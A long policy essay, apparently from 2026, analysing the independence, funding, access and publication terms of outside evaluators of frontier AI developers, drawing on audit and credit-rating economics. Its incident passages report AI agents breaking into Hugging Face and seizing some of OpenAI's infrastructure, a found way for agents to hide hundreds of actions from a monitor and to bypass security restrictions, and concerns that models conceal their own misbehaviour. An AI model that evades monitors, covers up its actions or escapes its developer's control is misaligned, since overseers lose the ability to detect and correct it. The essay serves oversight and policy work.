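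Developers can outbid evaluators for researchers because the same skill earns developers more money. A good researcher who raised the revenue of a company with $50 billion in annual revenue by 0.01% would be worth up to $5 million a year to it. If METR paid her the same amount, her pay would take 7% of what its donors committed in its best half-year. An evaluator's income depends on what people will pay for a test, which is far less than they pay for the model.

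The pay gap also creates a conflict of interest for evaluators who hope to join a developer later, and METR's refusal to accept developers' money does not remove it.

An evaluator can gain expertise by hiring a developer's former employees, but they may still own shares in the developer. Suppose an engineer leaves Anthropic with $5 million of its stock and joins an evaluator that pays her $250,000 a year. If a harsh report cut the share price by 2%, she would lose $100,000, or nearly five months' pay. Anthropic's stock-market listing makes this conflict of interest easier to remove, because former employees can sell their shares once any restrictions expire, and an evaluator could require them to do so. OpenAI's shares are harder to sell because the company is still private.

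Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These would make evaluators more independent but shrink their supply, which is already too small. A two-year ban on all evaluation work would leave an experienced engineer idle or, more likely, keep her at the developer. A narrower rule could apply only to evaluations of her former employer. She could then evaluate other leading developers' models, but if she still owned shares in her former employer, she might gain from finding fault with its rivals.

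The shortage is less severe for audits of a company's systems and procedures, because far more people have the skills. Outside evaluators could reserve their scarce model specialists for the work that requires them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors when no single organisation has all the necessary expertise. For example, a large accounting firm might check whether safety filters run on every conversation and bring in a group such as METR to test whether the filters work.

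### Will cheaper testing help outsiders?

AI can now do some of the evaluators' work, which might make the shortage of people matter less. The investigators at OpenAI had to use it. Semafor reports that they had roughly 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading full time at 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years to read them.

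The investigators therefore used AI agents for much of the analysis, but the agents were often unreliable. Semafor's columnist took this as a bad sign for the hope that good AI will protect people from bad AI. The agents may improve quickly, but for now an automated investigation needs experts who can spot errors in their analysis.

Automated testing may help internal teams more than outside evaluators, because outsiders have costs that automation doesn't reduce. Suppose a set of tests takes $2 million of skilled work, whoever does it, and an outsider also needs $1 million of legal negotiation, security checks and help from the developer's staff. The outsider costs 50% more than the internal team. If automation cuts the skilled work to $200,000, the internal team costs $200,000 and the outsider $1.2 million, six times as much. A developer that regards the two as interchangeable will have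 even less reason to hire an outside evaluator.

But if the outsider would find different problems, or be more widely believed, the developer will weigh the outsider's total cost against those benefits, not against the cost of the internal team. Suppose the benefits are worth $1.5 million to the developer. It would refuse to pay $3 million for the outside tests, but would pay $1.2 million if automation brought the price down that far. Automation could therefore raise demand for outsiders who offer something the internal team can't, and reduce it for those who only repeat the internal tests.

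Insiders' other large advantage is access. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it owned them. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. An outsider with equally good software would have needed Anthropic's permission to begin, and an enormous amount of computing power. A developer could also slow METR's automated evaluations by giving METR fewer free tokens.

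Anthropic was also using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude. This is convenient and may work well, but the search would be unreliable if Claude were concealing its misconduct. METR warned in October that AI systems could start to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. An outsider could run the same search with a model from a different company. Anthropic could do that too, but it would have to give a competitor's system access to its most sensitive records or obtain a copy that runs on its own machines.

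Developers have good security reasons to be careful about which evaluators they give access to. Earlier in 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Developers can reduce the risk by letting evaluators run their software inside the developer's systems and limiting what they can take out. If several evaluators could share the same secure set-up, each would also avoid much of the $1 million in extra costs. But developers would have to build it, and the company that controls the set-up also controls which records the software can search.

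## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

Besides controlling the records that outsiders can search, developers usually choose the evaluator, and some also pay it. Accounting firms and credit rating agencies have worked on these terms for decades, so economists have been able to study when the arrangement distorts their conclusions.

### What an auditor has to lose

*Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as the probability that the auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. Discovering a problem depends mostly on skill and effort, but reporting it depends on what the auditor would lose by doing so.

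An auditor's first year with a client is expensive because the auditor has to learn how the client's systems work. After that, it can do the job more cheaply than a new auditor could, and the client would rather not explain everything again. The auditor can therefore charge more than its costs year after year, but the client can threaten to take that future profit away.

The auditor's other clients limit the temptation. If people learn that an auditor hid a problem, its reports lose their value and it may lose everyone's business. A simplified version of the argument takes an auditor with N equal clients that finds a serious problem at one of them. Reporting the problem loses it that client for certain. Hiding the problem loses it every client if the truth comes out, which has probability p. On average, it keeps N − 1 clients if it reports and (1 − p) × N if it doesn't. Honesty pays when

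N − 1 > (1 − p) × N, which means p > 1/N

An auditor with four clients that each provide 25% of its income can expect to earn more by being honest only if dishonesty has more than a 25% chance of being exposed. With a hundred clients that each provide 1%, the threshold falls to 1%.

Accounting firms have behaved both better and worse than this predicts. In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2001) tested whether local offices of the five biggest American accounting firms went easy on their largest clients. They found that the offices were stricter with them, presumably because the failure of a large client brings lawsuits and bad publicity. But Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue, and Andersen still approved accounts that hid the company's debts. The career of the Houston partner in charge of the account depended on Enron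 far more than the firm's revenue did. A firm's overall dependence on a client can therefore understate the pressure on the people who write the report.

### Too few clients

There are only about half a dozen leading AI developers, so an evaluator can't spread its income across many of them. The international ethics code for accountants treats a listed client that provides more than 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to independence. The firm must adopt extra safeguards after two years and generally has to resign after five. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from six developers would get 16.7% from each, so every client would exceed the 15% threshold.

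An evaluator could depend less on AI developers by also selling to banks and retailers. Vals AI can do this fairly easily because its tests are industry-specific, but a group that studies whether unreleased models deceive their developers has less to offer a retailer.

The chance of exposure may also be low, because a model that an evaluator wrongly passed might cause no visible accident for years, or ever. And the formula assumes that the other clients leave once they learn of the dishonesty. Clients of a disgraced accounting firm leave because their own investors stop trusting the accounts. AI developers would leave a dishonest evaluator only if someone whose opinion mattered to them stopped trusting its evaluations.

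In a market with few buyers, losing one client can seriously hurt even an honest evaluator. Suppose an evaluator has four clients that each pay $5 million a year, and its staff cost $18 million. It publishes a harsh report and one client leaves. Its income falls to $15 million, and it must lay off about a sixth of its staff. If it instead had a hundred clients that each paid $200,000, it could lose one without laying anyone off.

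Developers can also end up with lenient evaluators without anyone lying, because reasonable experts disagree about borderline evidence. If developers drop evaluators after bad reports, stricter evaluators will gradually lose work to more lenient ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence depends partly on whether an unfavourable report has consequences for the auditor, such as lost business.

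Developers have discussed a measure that could make evaluators more dependent on their clients. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the measure would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets. If the rule applied to individual employees, an evaluator could still send separate teams to several companies. If it applied to the whole organisation, a small evaluator might have only one client, and under the formula honesty is never profitable when N = 1.

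### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' incentives took place in Gujarat, in western India. The state requires factories that are likely to pollute heavily to hire private auditors, who measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

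| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | Negotiated, and often too low for proper testing | Fixed, and high enough to cover testing and a modest profit |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors expected | Engineers measured a random sample of readings again |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate readings, in the second year |

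The researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system so they could compare auditors' reports with true pollution levels in both groups. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as they would if auditors had made up numbers to keep their clients out of trouble.

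Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditing firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the problem had been their incentives more than their character or skill.

Average emissions from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

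The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them, how much they were paid and how their work was checked, all at once, so the experiment doesn't prove that companies shouldn't pay their auditors. A government that copied only the central payment might achieve little, because plants could still choose auditors known for low readings. Repeat checks alone might have produced much of the benefit. The experiment does show that the combined changes worked, and that the old system had provided almost no useful information.

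The package would also need changes for AI. An engineer can remeasure the soot from a chimney, but two good evaluators may disagree about whether a model would deceive its developer, with no instrument to settle the matter. Repeat checks would work better on narrower questions, such as whether a reported test score can be reproduced or whether a monitoring system covered every conversation. Random assignment is also less useful when only two or three organisations can do the work.

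### Shopping for a credit rating

Credit ratings resemble AI evaluations more closely in one way, because the rater gives an opinion about a rare future event. Before 2008, a bank that had bundled mortgages into a security could ask several agencies what rating each would probably give. It then paid for the rating it liked, and the other agencies earned little or nothing. As Scholl points out, any penalty for an inaccurate rating would probably come about a decade later, while agencies that refused to give the ratings banks wanted would lose market share at once.

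*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) showed that publishing only the most favorable rating inflates published ratings even if the agencies are honest. Suppose a security deserves a score of 70 out of 100, and each agency's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the bank selling the security asks two agencies and publishes only the higher score, the published score averages about 71. With four agencies, it averages about 72. If the security is more complicated and the standard deviation is 10, those averages rise to about 76 and 80. Investors who don't know about the unpublished scores will think the security is much safer than it is.

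Inflation in this model grows with complexity because honest raters disagree more about complicated things. If developers could shop in this way, they would gain little on a test with clear right answers, such as a set of coding problems, but much more on whether an AI model is likely to pursue its own aims, where evaluators' methods differ and the results are hard to interpret.

In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), agencies may also inflate ratings deliberately. In simplified form, an agency does so if the fee it gains exceeds the expected damage to its reputation, or

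fee > p × R

where p is the chance that investors discover the inflation and R is the future profit the agency would then lose. If the fee is $1 million and R is $50 million, the agency inflates when p is below 2%. If a competitor takes half its future business, R falls to $25 million and the agency inflates when p is below 4%. Competition also lets the bank take its business elsewhere. In their model, two agencies can therefore leave investors worse off than one. Inflation is also more likely in booms, when more investors take ratings on trust.

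Studies of real ratings support these theories. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rose and became worse at predicting defaults. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that mortgage securities sold by large issuers in the boom years of 2004 to 2006 later lost more value than similarly rated ones from small issuers. This suggests that agencies were more generous to their biggest customers. The same bias could be widespread in AI auditing, where every customer is big.

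*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) comes closest to isolating the effect of who pays. Investors used to pay for ratings by subscribing to them. Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. Between those dates, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greatest, which were those likely to bring in larger fees or of lower quality.

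This is better evidence about payment than the Gujarat experiment, because S&P changed how it charged and Moody's provides a comparison. It is weaker in other ways, since S&P chose when to switch and higher ratings are not necessarily wrong. But it is hard to explain why only the bonds with the greatest conflict of interest would have deserved better ratings.

### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the largest current example of a developer paying its evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting and "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Anthropic has given no date for moving to the pooled or government funding it prefers.

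By DeAngelo's measure, Accenture is unusually independent. In its announcement of the partnership, Accenture reports revenue of about $70 billion a year and about 9,000 clients. It also says that Faculty has tested models for several leading developers. If Anthropic's entire contribution of at least $200 million a year went to Accenture, it would be about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. METR or Apollo would depend far more on a contract of that size. Anthropic could easily become the most important client for Faculty's own specialists, however.

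The larger conflict comes from Accenture's other business. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group, and Anthropic announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use its Claude models. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A damaging report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales, even if Anthropic never retaliated. Suppose Accenture earned $2 billion a year from helping clients use Claude. If a harsh report reduced that by 10%, it would lose $200 million, as much as if Anthropic had cancelled an evaluation contract of that size.

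Accenture also has a reason to find serious faults, since its clients would blame it if Claude damaged their businesses. But it could serve that interest by reporting the faults to Anthropic privately.

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an embedded evaluator independent. According to AFP, they wanted evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with leading developers and no payment that depends on their findings. They also said developers should not own or govern evaluators. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. The conditions AFP reports would still let a developer pay a fixed price for an evaluation.

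Financial auditors face stricter rules. After Enron collapsed, Congress banned accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. SEC rules also generally forbid direct business relationships between auditors and the companies they audit, apart from ordinary purchases and professional services. Forming a joint business group with a company would probably disqualify an accounting firm from auditing that company's accounts. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Illinois ban on auditors with a "financial interest" in the developer, but it is unclear whether a joint business would count as a financial interest.

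### Evaluators who work for free

METR told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI still controlled much of the work. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI limited the outside investigation to one week of the two-month incident. The investigators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first invited them for two days and then asked them back twice. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said they learned important things, such as how the agents had organised themselves, only on the last of their six days.

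Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, "arguably not even the most important parts". He considered the agents' takeover of some of OpenAI's own infrastructure more important. METR expressed appreciation for OpenAI in its report and explained in a footnote that this kind of work depends on "strong working relationships with companies".

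Evaluators depend on AI developers for access, which donors cannot provide. If one of METR's five past partners in risk assessment shut it out, METR would lose a fifth of those partners, however much funding it had.

Evaluators may also stand to lose future access. OpenAI's November agreements cover short pilots, with larger projects to follow if both sides agree. As quoted by thezvi, OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models. A broader METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is "pending mutual agreement on the assessment scope". Reuters reports that SecureBio is in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and publication rights after the current review.

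A developer may limit an evaluator's access at first for innocent reasons, such as needing to know that the evaluator can keep secrets. But SecureBio's staff know that Anthropic will read their review before deciding on their access, so they have something to lose even if Anthropic would never punish criticism.

Developers choose which organisation to hire, and they also influence who does the work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an evaluator's team and choose which employees the team may speak to. The article also reports that OpenAI gives different evaluators different terms. If OpenAI rejected the most persistent researcher on a team, readers of the final report might never know.

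METR has tried to remove its financial conflicts of interest. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and provided less than half its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR no longer takes such donations. But AFP reports that David Sacks has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

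METR's record is still better than one would expect from DeAngelo's argument alone. METR depends on Anthropic for access, yet it has published harsh criticism of the company's evidence. One reason may be that METR, unlike an evaluator paid by developers, has donors who want critical work, so it would lose money if it became known for being soft.

### An offer to buy the evaluator

Goodfire, one of the four evaluators that signed with OpenAI in November, has a different kind of conflict. It sells software for studying what happens inside an AI model. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer. OpenAI was trying to understand its security breaches and considered buying the startup.

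OpenAI and Goodfire did not agree on an acquisition. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays The Information's account that Goodfire's managers saw more long-term value in staying independent and selling to several developers. That fits DeAngelo's argument, because a company with several customers can more easily risk annoying one of them.

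But a possible sale could matter much more to Goodfire's owners than any evaluation fee. Investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February, so a $5 billion sale would gain its shareholders $3.75 billion. If a harsh report reduced the chance of the sale by ten percentage points, it would cost them $375 million on average. Goodfire turned OpenAI down, so its managers may not want to sell, but its employees and investors could still hope that OpenAI will try again.

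Goodfire also has a tie to OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, which invested $1 million in it in 2025. The sum is probably too small to affect Goodfire's judgment, but anyone who doubted a critical Goodfire report on OpenAI would mention the investment.

These conflicts matter less if Goodfire is working as a contractor. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and thezvi thinks the project looks a lot like contract work. A developer can reasonably hire a specialist to help it find faults. The conflicts become a problem if the developer then presents the specialist's involvement as independent verification.

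### What can be said for developer payment

Anthropic cites "the importance and urgency of this work" as its reason for paying Accenture, and speed is an advantage of this arrangement. The company announced the partnership six days after its chief executive promised to admit outside evaluators, while Congress has been considering the FRONTIER Act since July.

Developer payment also puts the cost on the companies that create the risk. If evaluation is part of the cost of building a dangerous product safely, it seems fair for the developer and its customers to pay for it, rather than taxpayers and charitable donors, who have other uses for their money. According to the theory of seller-paid certification, buyers can also learn something from a developer's refusal to pay.

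Other payers have conflicts of interest too. An investor who already owns a bond doesn't want a rating agency to downgrade it, and a foundation may prefer findings that support its other grants. Letting developers choose their evaluators can also help them get the right expertise. A developer worried about its monitoring software can hire people who know how to attack such software, while a lottery might assign it biology specialists.

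Most of these arguments support making developers pay for evaluation, but few support letting them choose the evaluator. Existing arrangements show that the two decisions are separate.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Faculty | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI, with METR's agreement | METR's donors |
| Gujarat's experimental system | A lottery | A central fund |
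| US drug approval | The law, which names the regulator | Drug companies, partly through fees |

A developer could copy the drug companies' arrangement by paying a fixed sum to an independent body and letting that body pick the evaluator. This needs no new law.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields. It concluded that effective audits need auditors who are chosen and paid independently of the organization they audit, along with access, clear standards and transparent reports. The Gujarat experiment supports independent selection and payment, but it tested them only in combination with repeat checks.

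Repeat checks are probably the easiest part of that package to adopt. If an evaluation costs $8 million and a second evaluator repeats a randomly chosen tenth of it, the extra cost might be about $800,000, plus the expense of giving the second team access. The first evaluator wouldn't know in advance which parts the second would repeat, so the checks would raise p in DeAngelo's formula. Raising p matters most when N is small.

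Bolton and colleagues recommend that agencies charge before they tell the issuer its rating, and that every rating they produce become public. For AI, developers could announce each evaluation when it begins and pay the full fee whatever the result. They could then no longer try several evaluators and mention only the most favorable one. Charging in advance doesn't work well without disclosure. In 2008 the three big rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge banks for initial reviews of mortgage securities, but a bank could still pay for several reviews and use the best rating.

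Longer contracts could also help. If a developer can cancel at any time, an evaluator risks its whole income from that client with every report. If the contract guarantees $5 million a year for five years, an evaluator that publishes a harsh report after the first year will still receive the remaining $20 million. The pressure to please the developer returns as renewal approaches. A ban on renewal would remove that pressure, but a new evaluator would then have to learn the developer's systems every five years, and there are few evaluators to rotate among.

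A developer that insists on choosing and paying its evaluator can still give access to a second one that it doesn't pay. Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to companies' credit risk after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating the same companies, apparently because S&P worried about looking bad in comparison. Anthropic now has both kinds of evaluator, since it pays Faculty, while METR uses its own money. If both examined some of the same claims, Faculty would have to consider how a lenient verdict would look beside METR's.

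## Who receives and uses what evaluators find?

Readers can compare METR's and Faculty's verdicts on a developer only if they see both, and evaluators often write much more than they publish. After METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every weakness that affected safeguards in live use, but they had not checked the fixes.

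OpenAI's engineers needed the details to fix the system. Most other people wanted to know whether the fixes had worked, but they could not learn this from either document.

### Four audiences

| Audience | What it needs to know | What it can do | What it may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | How each failure happens, in enough detail to reproduce it | Fix the fault, retrain the model or delay a release | Almost everything the evaluator finds |
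| Regulators | Whether the developer broke the law or a model endangers outsiders | Investigate, fine or sue | What the law lets them demand, plus what developers volunteer |
| Business users | Whether the system works in their own setting | Change supplier, limit the use or add human checks | Published reports, plus whatever their contracts provide |
| The public | How serious the risks are and whether developers keep their promises | Vote, protest, stop using a product or sue after an injury | Published reports |

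Developers have a reason to worry about what evaluators write down because regulators can take action against them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A candid evaluation could become evidence in a case like this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that developers and evaluators should agree in advance on how to handle legally compelled disclosures.

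The intended audience also affects what evaluators test. Suppose testers attack a model 1,000 times with the most cunning prompts they can write, and 50 attacks succeed. The developer wants the transcripts of those 50. A regulator wants to know whether the worst of them could have led to a disaster. A bank that uses the model to answer customers' questions learns little from the 5% success rate, because few of its customers are attacking the model. It would learn more from a count of the wrong answers to 10,000 ordinary banking questions, but the regulator would learn almost nothing about catastrophic risk from that test.

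### The dispute over editorial control

Developers have often controlled what evaluators tell the public. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

In September, Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as October 5. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8.

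Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

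The monitoring exercise did not follow that practice. CNA reported two weeks later that METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, although they expected more transparency in future. The researchers had done the work in July and August, so OpenAI's policy may have changed since it agreed the terms.

The right to disclose redactions matters a lot to readers. Suppose a developer removes something important from 20 of every 100 reports. If evaluators can't mention the removals, readers have to assume that any given report has a 20% chance of missing something important. If evaluators disclose them, readers know which 20 reports to distrust and can rely on the other 80. Disclosure also gives the developer more reason to redact sparingly, because each important redaction makes a report less convincing.

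The companies have reason to guard their trade secrets, since an evaluator could take them to a competitor. They have discussed having employees watch embedded evaluators as they work. But a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. The design of a monitoring system, for example, is valuable to competitors and may also best explain what the system misses. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Under such terms, a developer that defines confidentiality broadly has close to a veto over what the evaluator publishes.

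Evaluators may also soften their reports even when no contract requires it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by the findings and said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, apart from OpenAI's redactions and these edits. But they acknowledged that they did not want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

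### OpenAI's four agreements

The November agreements show the terms a developer was willing to accept after this dispute. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes four pilots and common rules on matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports |
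| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during the run, along with its transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for bad behaviour such as deception | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | A report that covers only released models |
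| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Lessons from the work as it progresses |

Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The other evaluators write for the public as well as for OpenAI, and the terms they work under show how much of their evidence the public is likely to see.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four questions for its team to answer over four months: whether training encourages models to subvert OpenAI's controls, whether tests can provoke models into doing so, whether models have done so while OpenAI's staff were using them, and whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about subversion.

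UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would reveal intellectual property, but not merely because the information looks bad. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI must approve them. If other employees approach Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR.

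Apollo's terms, as they appear in thezvi, also require confirmation before Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say. For example, Apollo could not publish an engineer's remark that a monitor was switched off for a weekend unless OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of rumors, but it could also discourage Apollo from pursuing leads that only an employee could confirm.

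Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms. It says Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks from early December, without payment from OpenAI. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. They can also request more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish its requests, OpenAI's refusals and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

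Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. The second restriction matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing internal tests. The public could therefore learn how well OpenAI checks its released models but not how well it checks more dangerous ones.

The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. Because the foundation appoints OpenAI's board, the committee is more likely than most readers to get OpenAI to act on the findings. But reporting to the committee can't replace a public report, because outsiders would still have to trust the committee to act.

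### Does this amount to employee-level access?

In September, Altman promised evaluators access like an employee's, but Transluce writes that its own access "is not comparable". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

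OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour, but the first phase covers a single training run. thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though such checks were a main reason for embedding evaluators.

OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for assessing safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

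A narrow pilot may be reasonable when neither side has done this before, and it can answer a narrow question well. But a narrow scope makes it much harder to find problems that nobody suspects. For example, an evaluator that studies one training run would not notice that safety filters had stopped working on some other part of the company's traffic. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* instead recommends that developers grant evaluators' requests by default and give a specific reason whenever they refuse one.

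The limits could prevent Apollo from answering the agreed questions. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), researchers at Nightingale think Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive finding. If so, Apollo has the right to explain why. An inconclusive report would then give readers some evidence about OpenAI's openness, but no new information about the models.

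### Three dismissed researchers

Embedded evaluators depend on employees willing to help them. OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators.

The company's stated reason, as thezvi summarises it, was that they had shared information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. The researchers say they fear that OpenAI is retreating from its promise. Mikita Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

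Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the dismissals were fair. A company has to be able to enforce confidentiality, and an employee can break a reasonable rule with good intentions. The researchers also have a grievance that may colour their view of the November agreements. Even if OpenAI had sound grounds, the dismissals could deter other employees from speaking openly to evaluators, because an engineer who is unsure what she may share now has a good reason to share less.

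### Conditions for independence

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms so that none has to bargain alone. More than 200 researchers have now signed the September letter on embedded evaluators. Besides the limits on commercial ties, the signatories demand independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation, according to Reuters.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is more specific. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators should at least be able to ask a model open-ended questions, and ideally have access to its inner workings. They need enough computing power to explore unexpected results and repeat their tests, and enough time to be thorough. They also need control over the scope of their work, their methods and how results are presented, and they should be open about how they reached their conclusions.

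Transluce plans to publish a comparison of its working conditions with the AEF-1 standard. It should do fairly well on time, since six weeks is about 30 working days before subtracting holidays, and the standard treats 20 as a common minimum. It will do less well on scope, because OpenAI chose which tests and models it could see. Such a comparison would let readers judge how much weight to give a report and let other evaluators demand the same terms.

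No standard can stop a developer from denying further access to an evaluator that annoys it. Evaluators could resist by refusing any contract that falls short of AEF-1. This would work only if nearly all capable evaluators refused together, and even then a developer might find a less demanding firm.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a neutral arbitration authority that could make binding rulings on disputes between evaluators and developers. Before testing began, the evaluator would list the evidence it needed, and a developer that objected would have to offer an alternative. If the two still disagreed, the authority would decide. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a valid finding, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding documents.

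### Adopters and affected communities

Better terms for embedded evaluators would still leave out many people who need evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues argue that current plans confuse whom to evaluate with whose decisions the evidence should support. The results therefore mostly help the biggest developers and the officials who worry about catastrophic risk. For example, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

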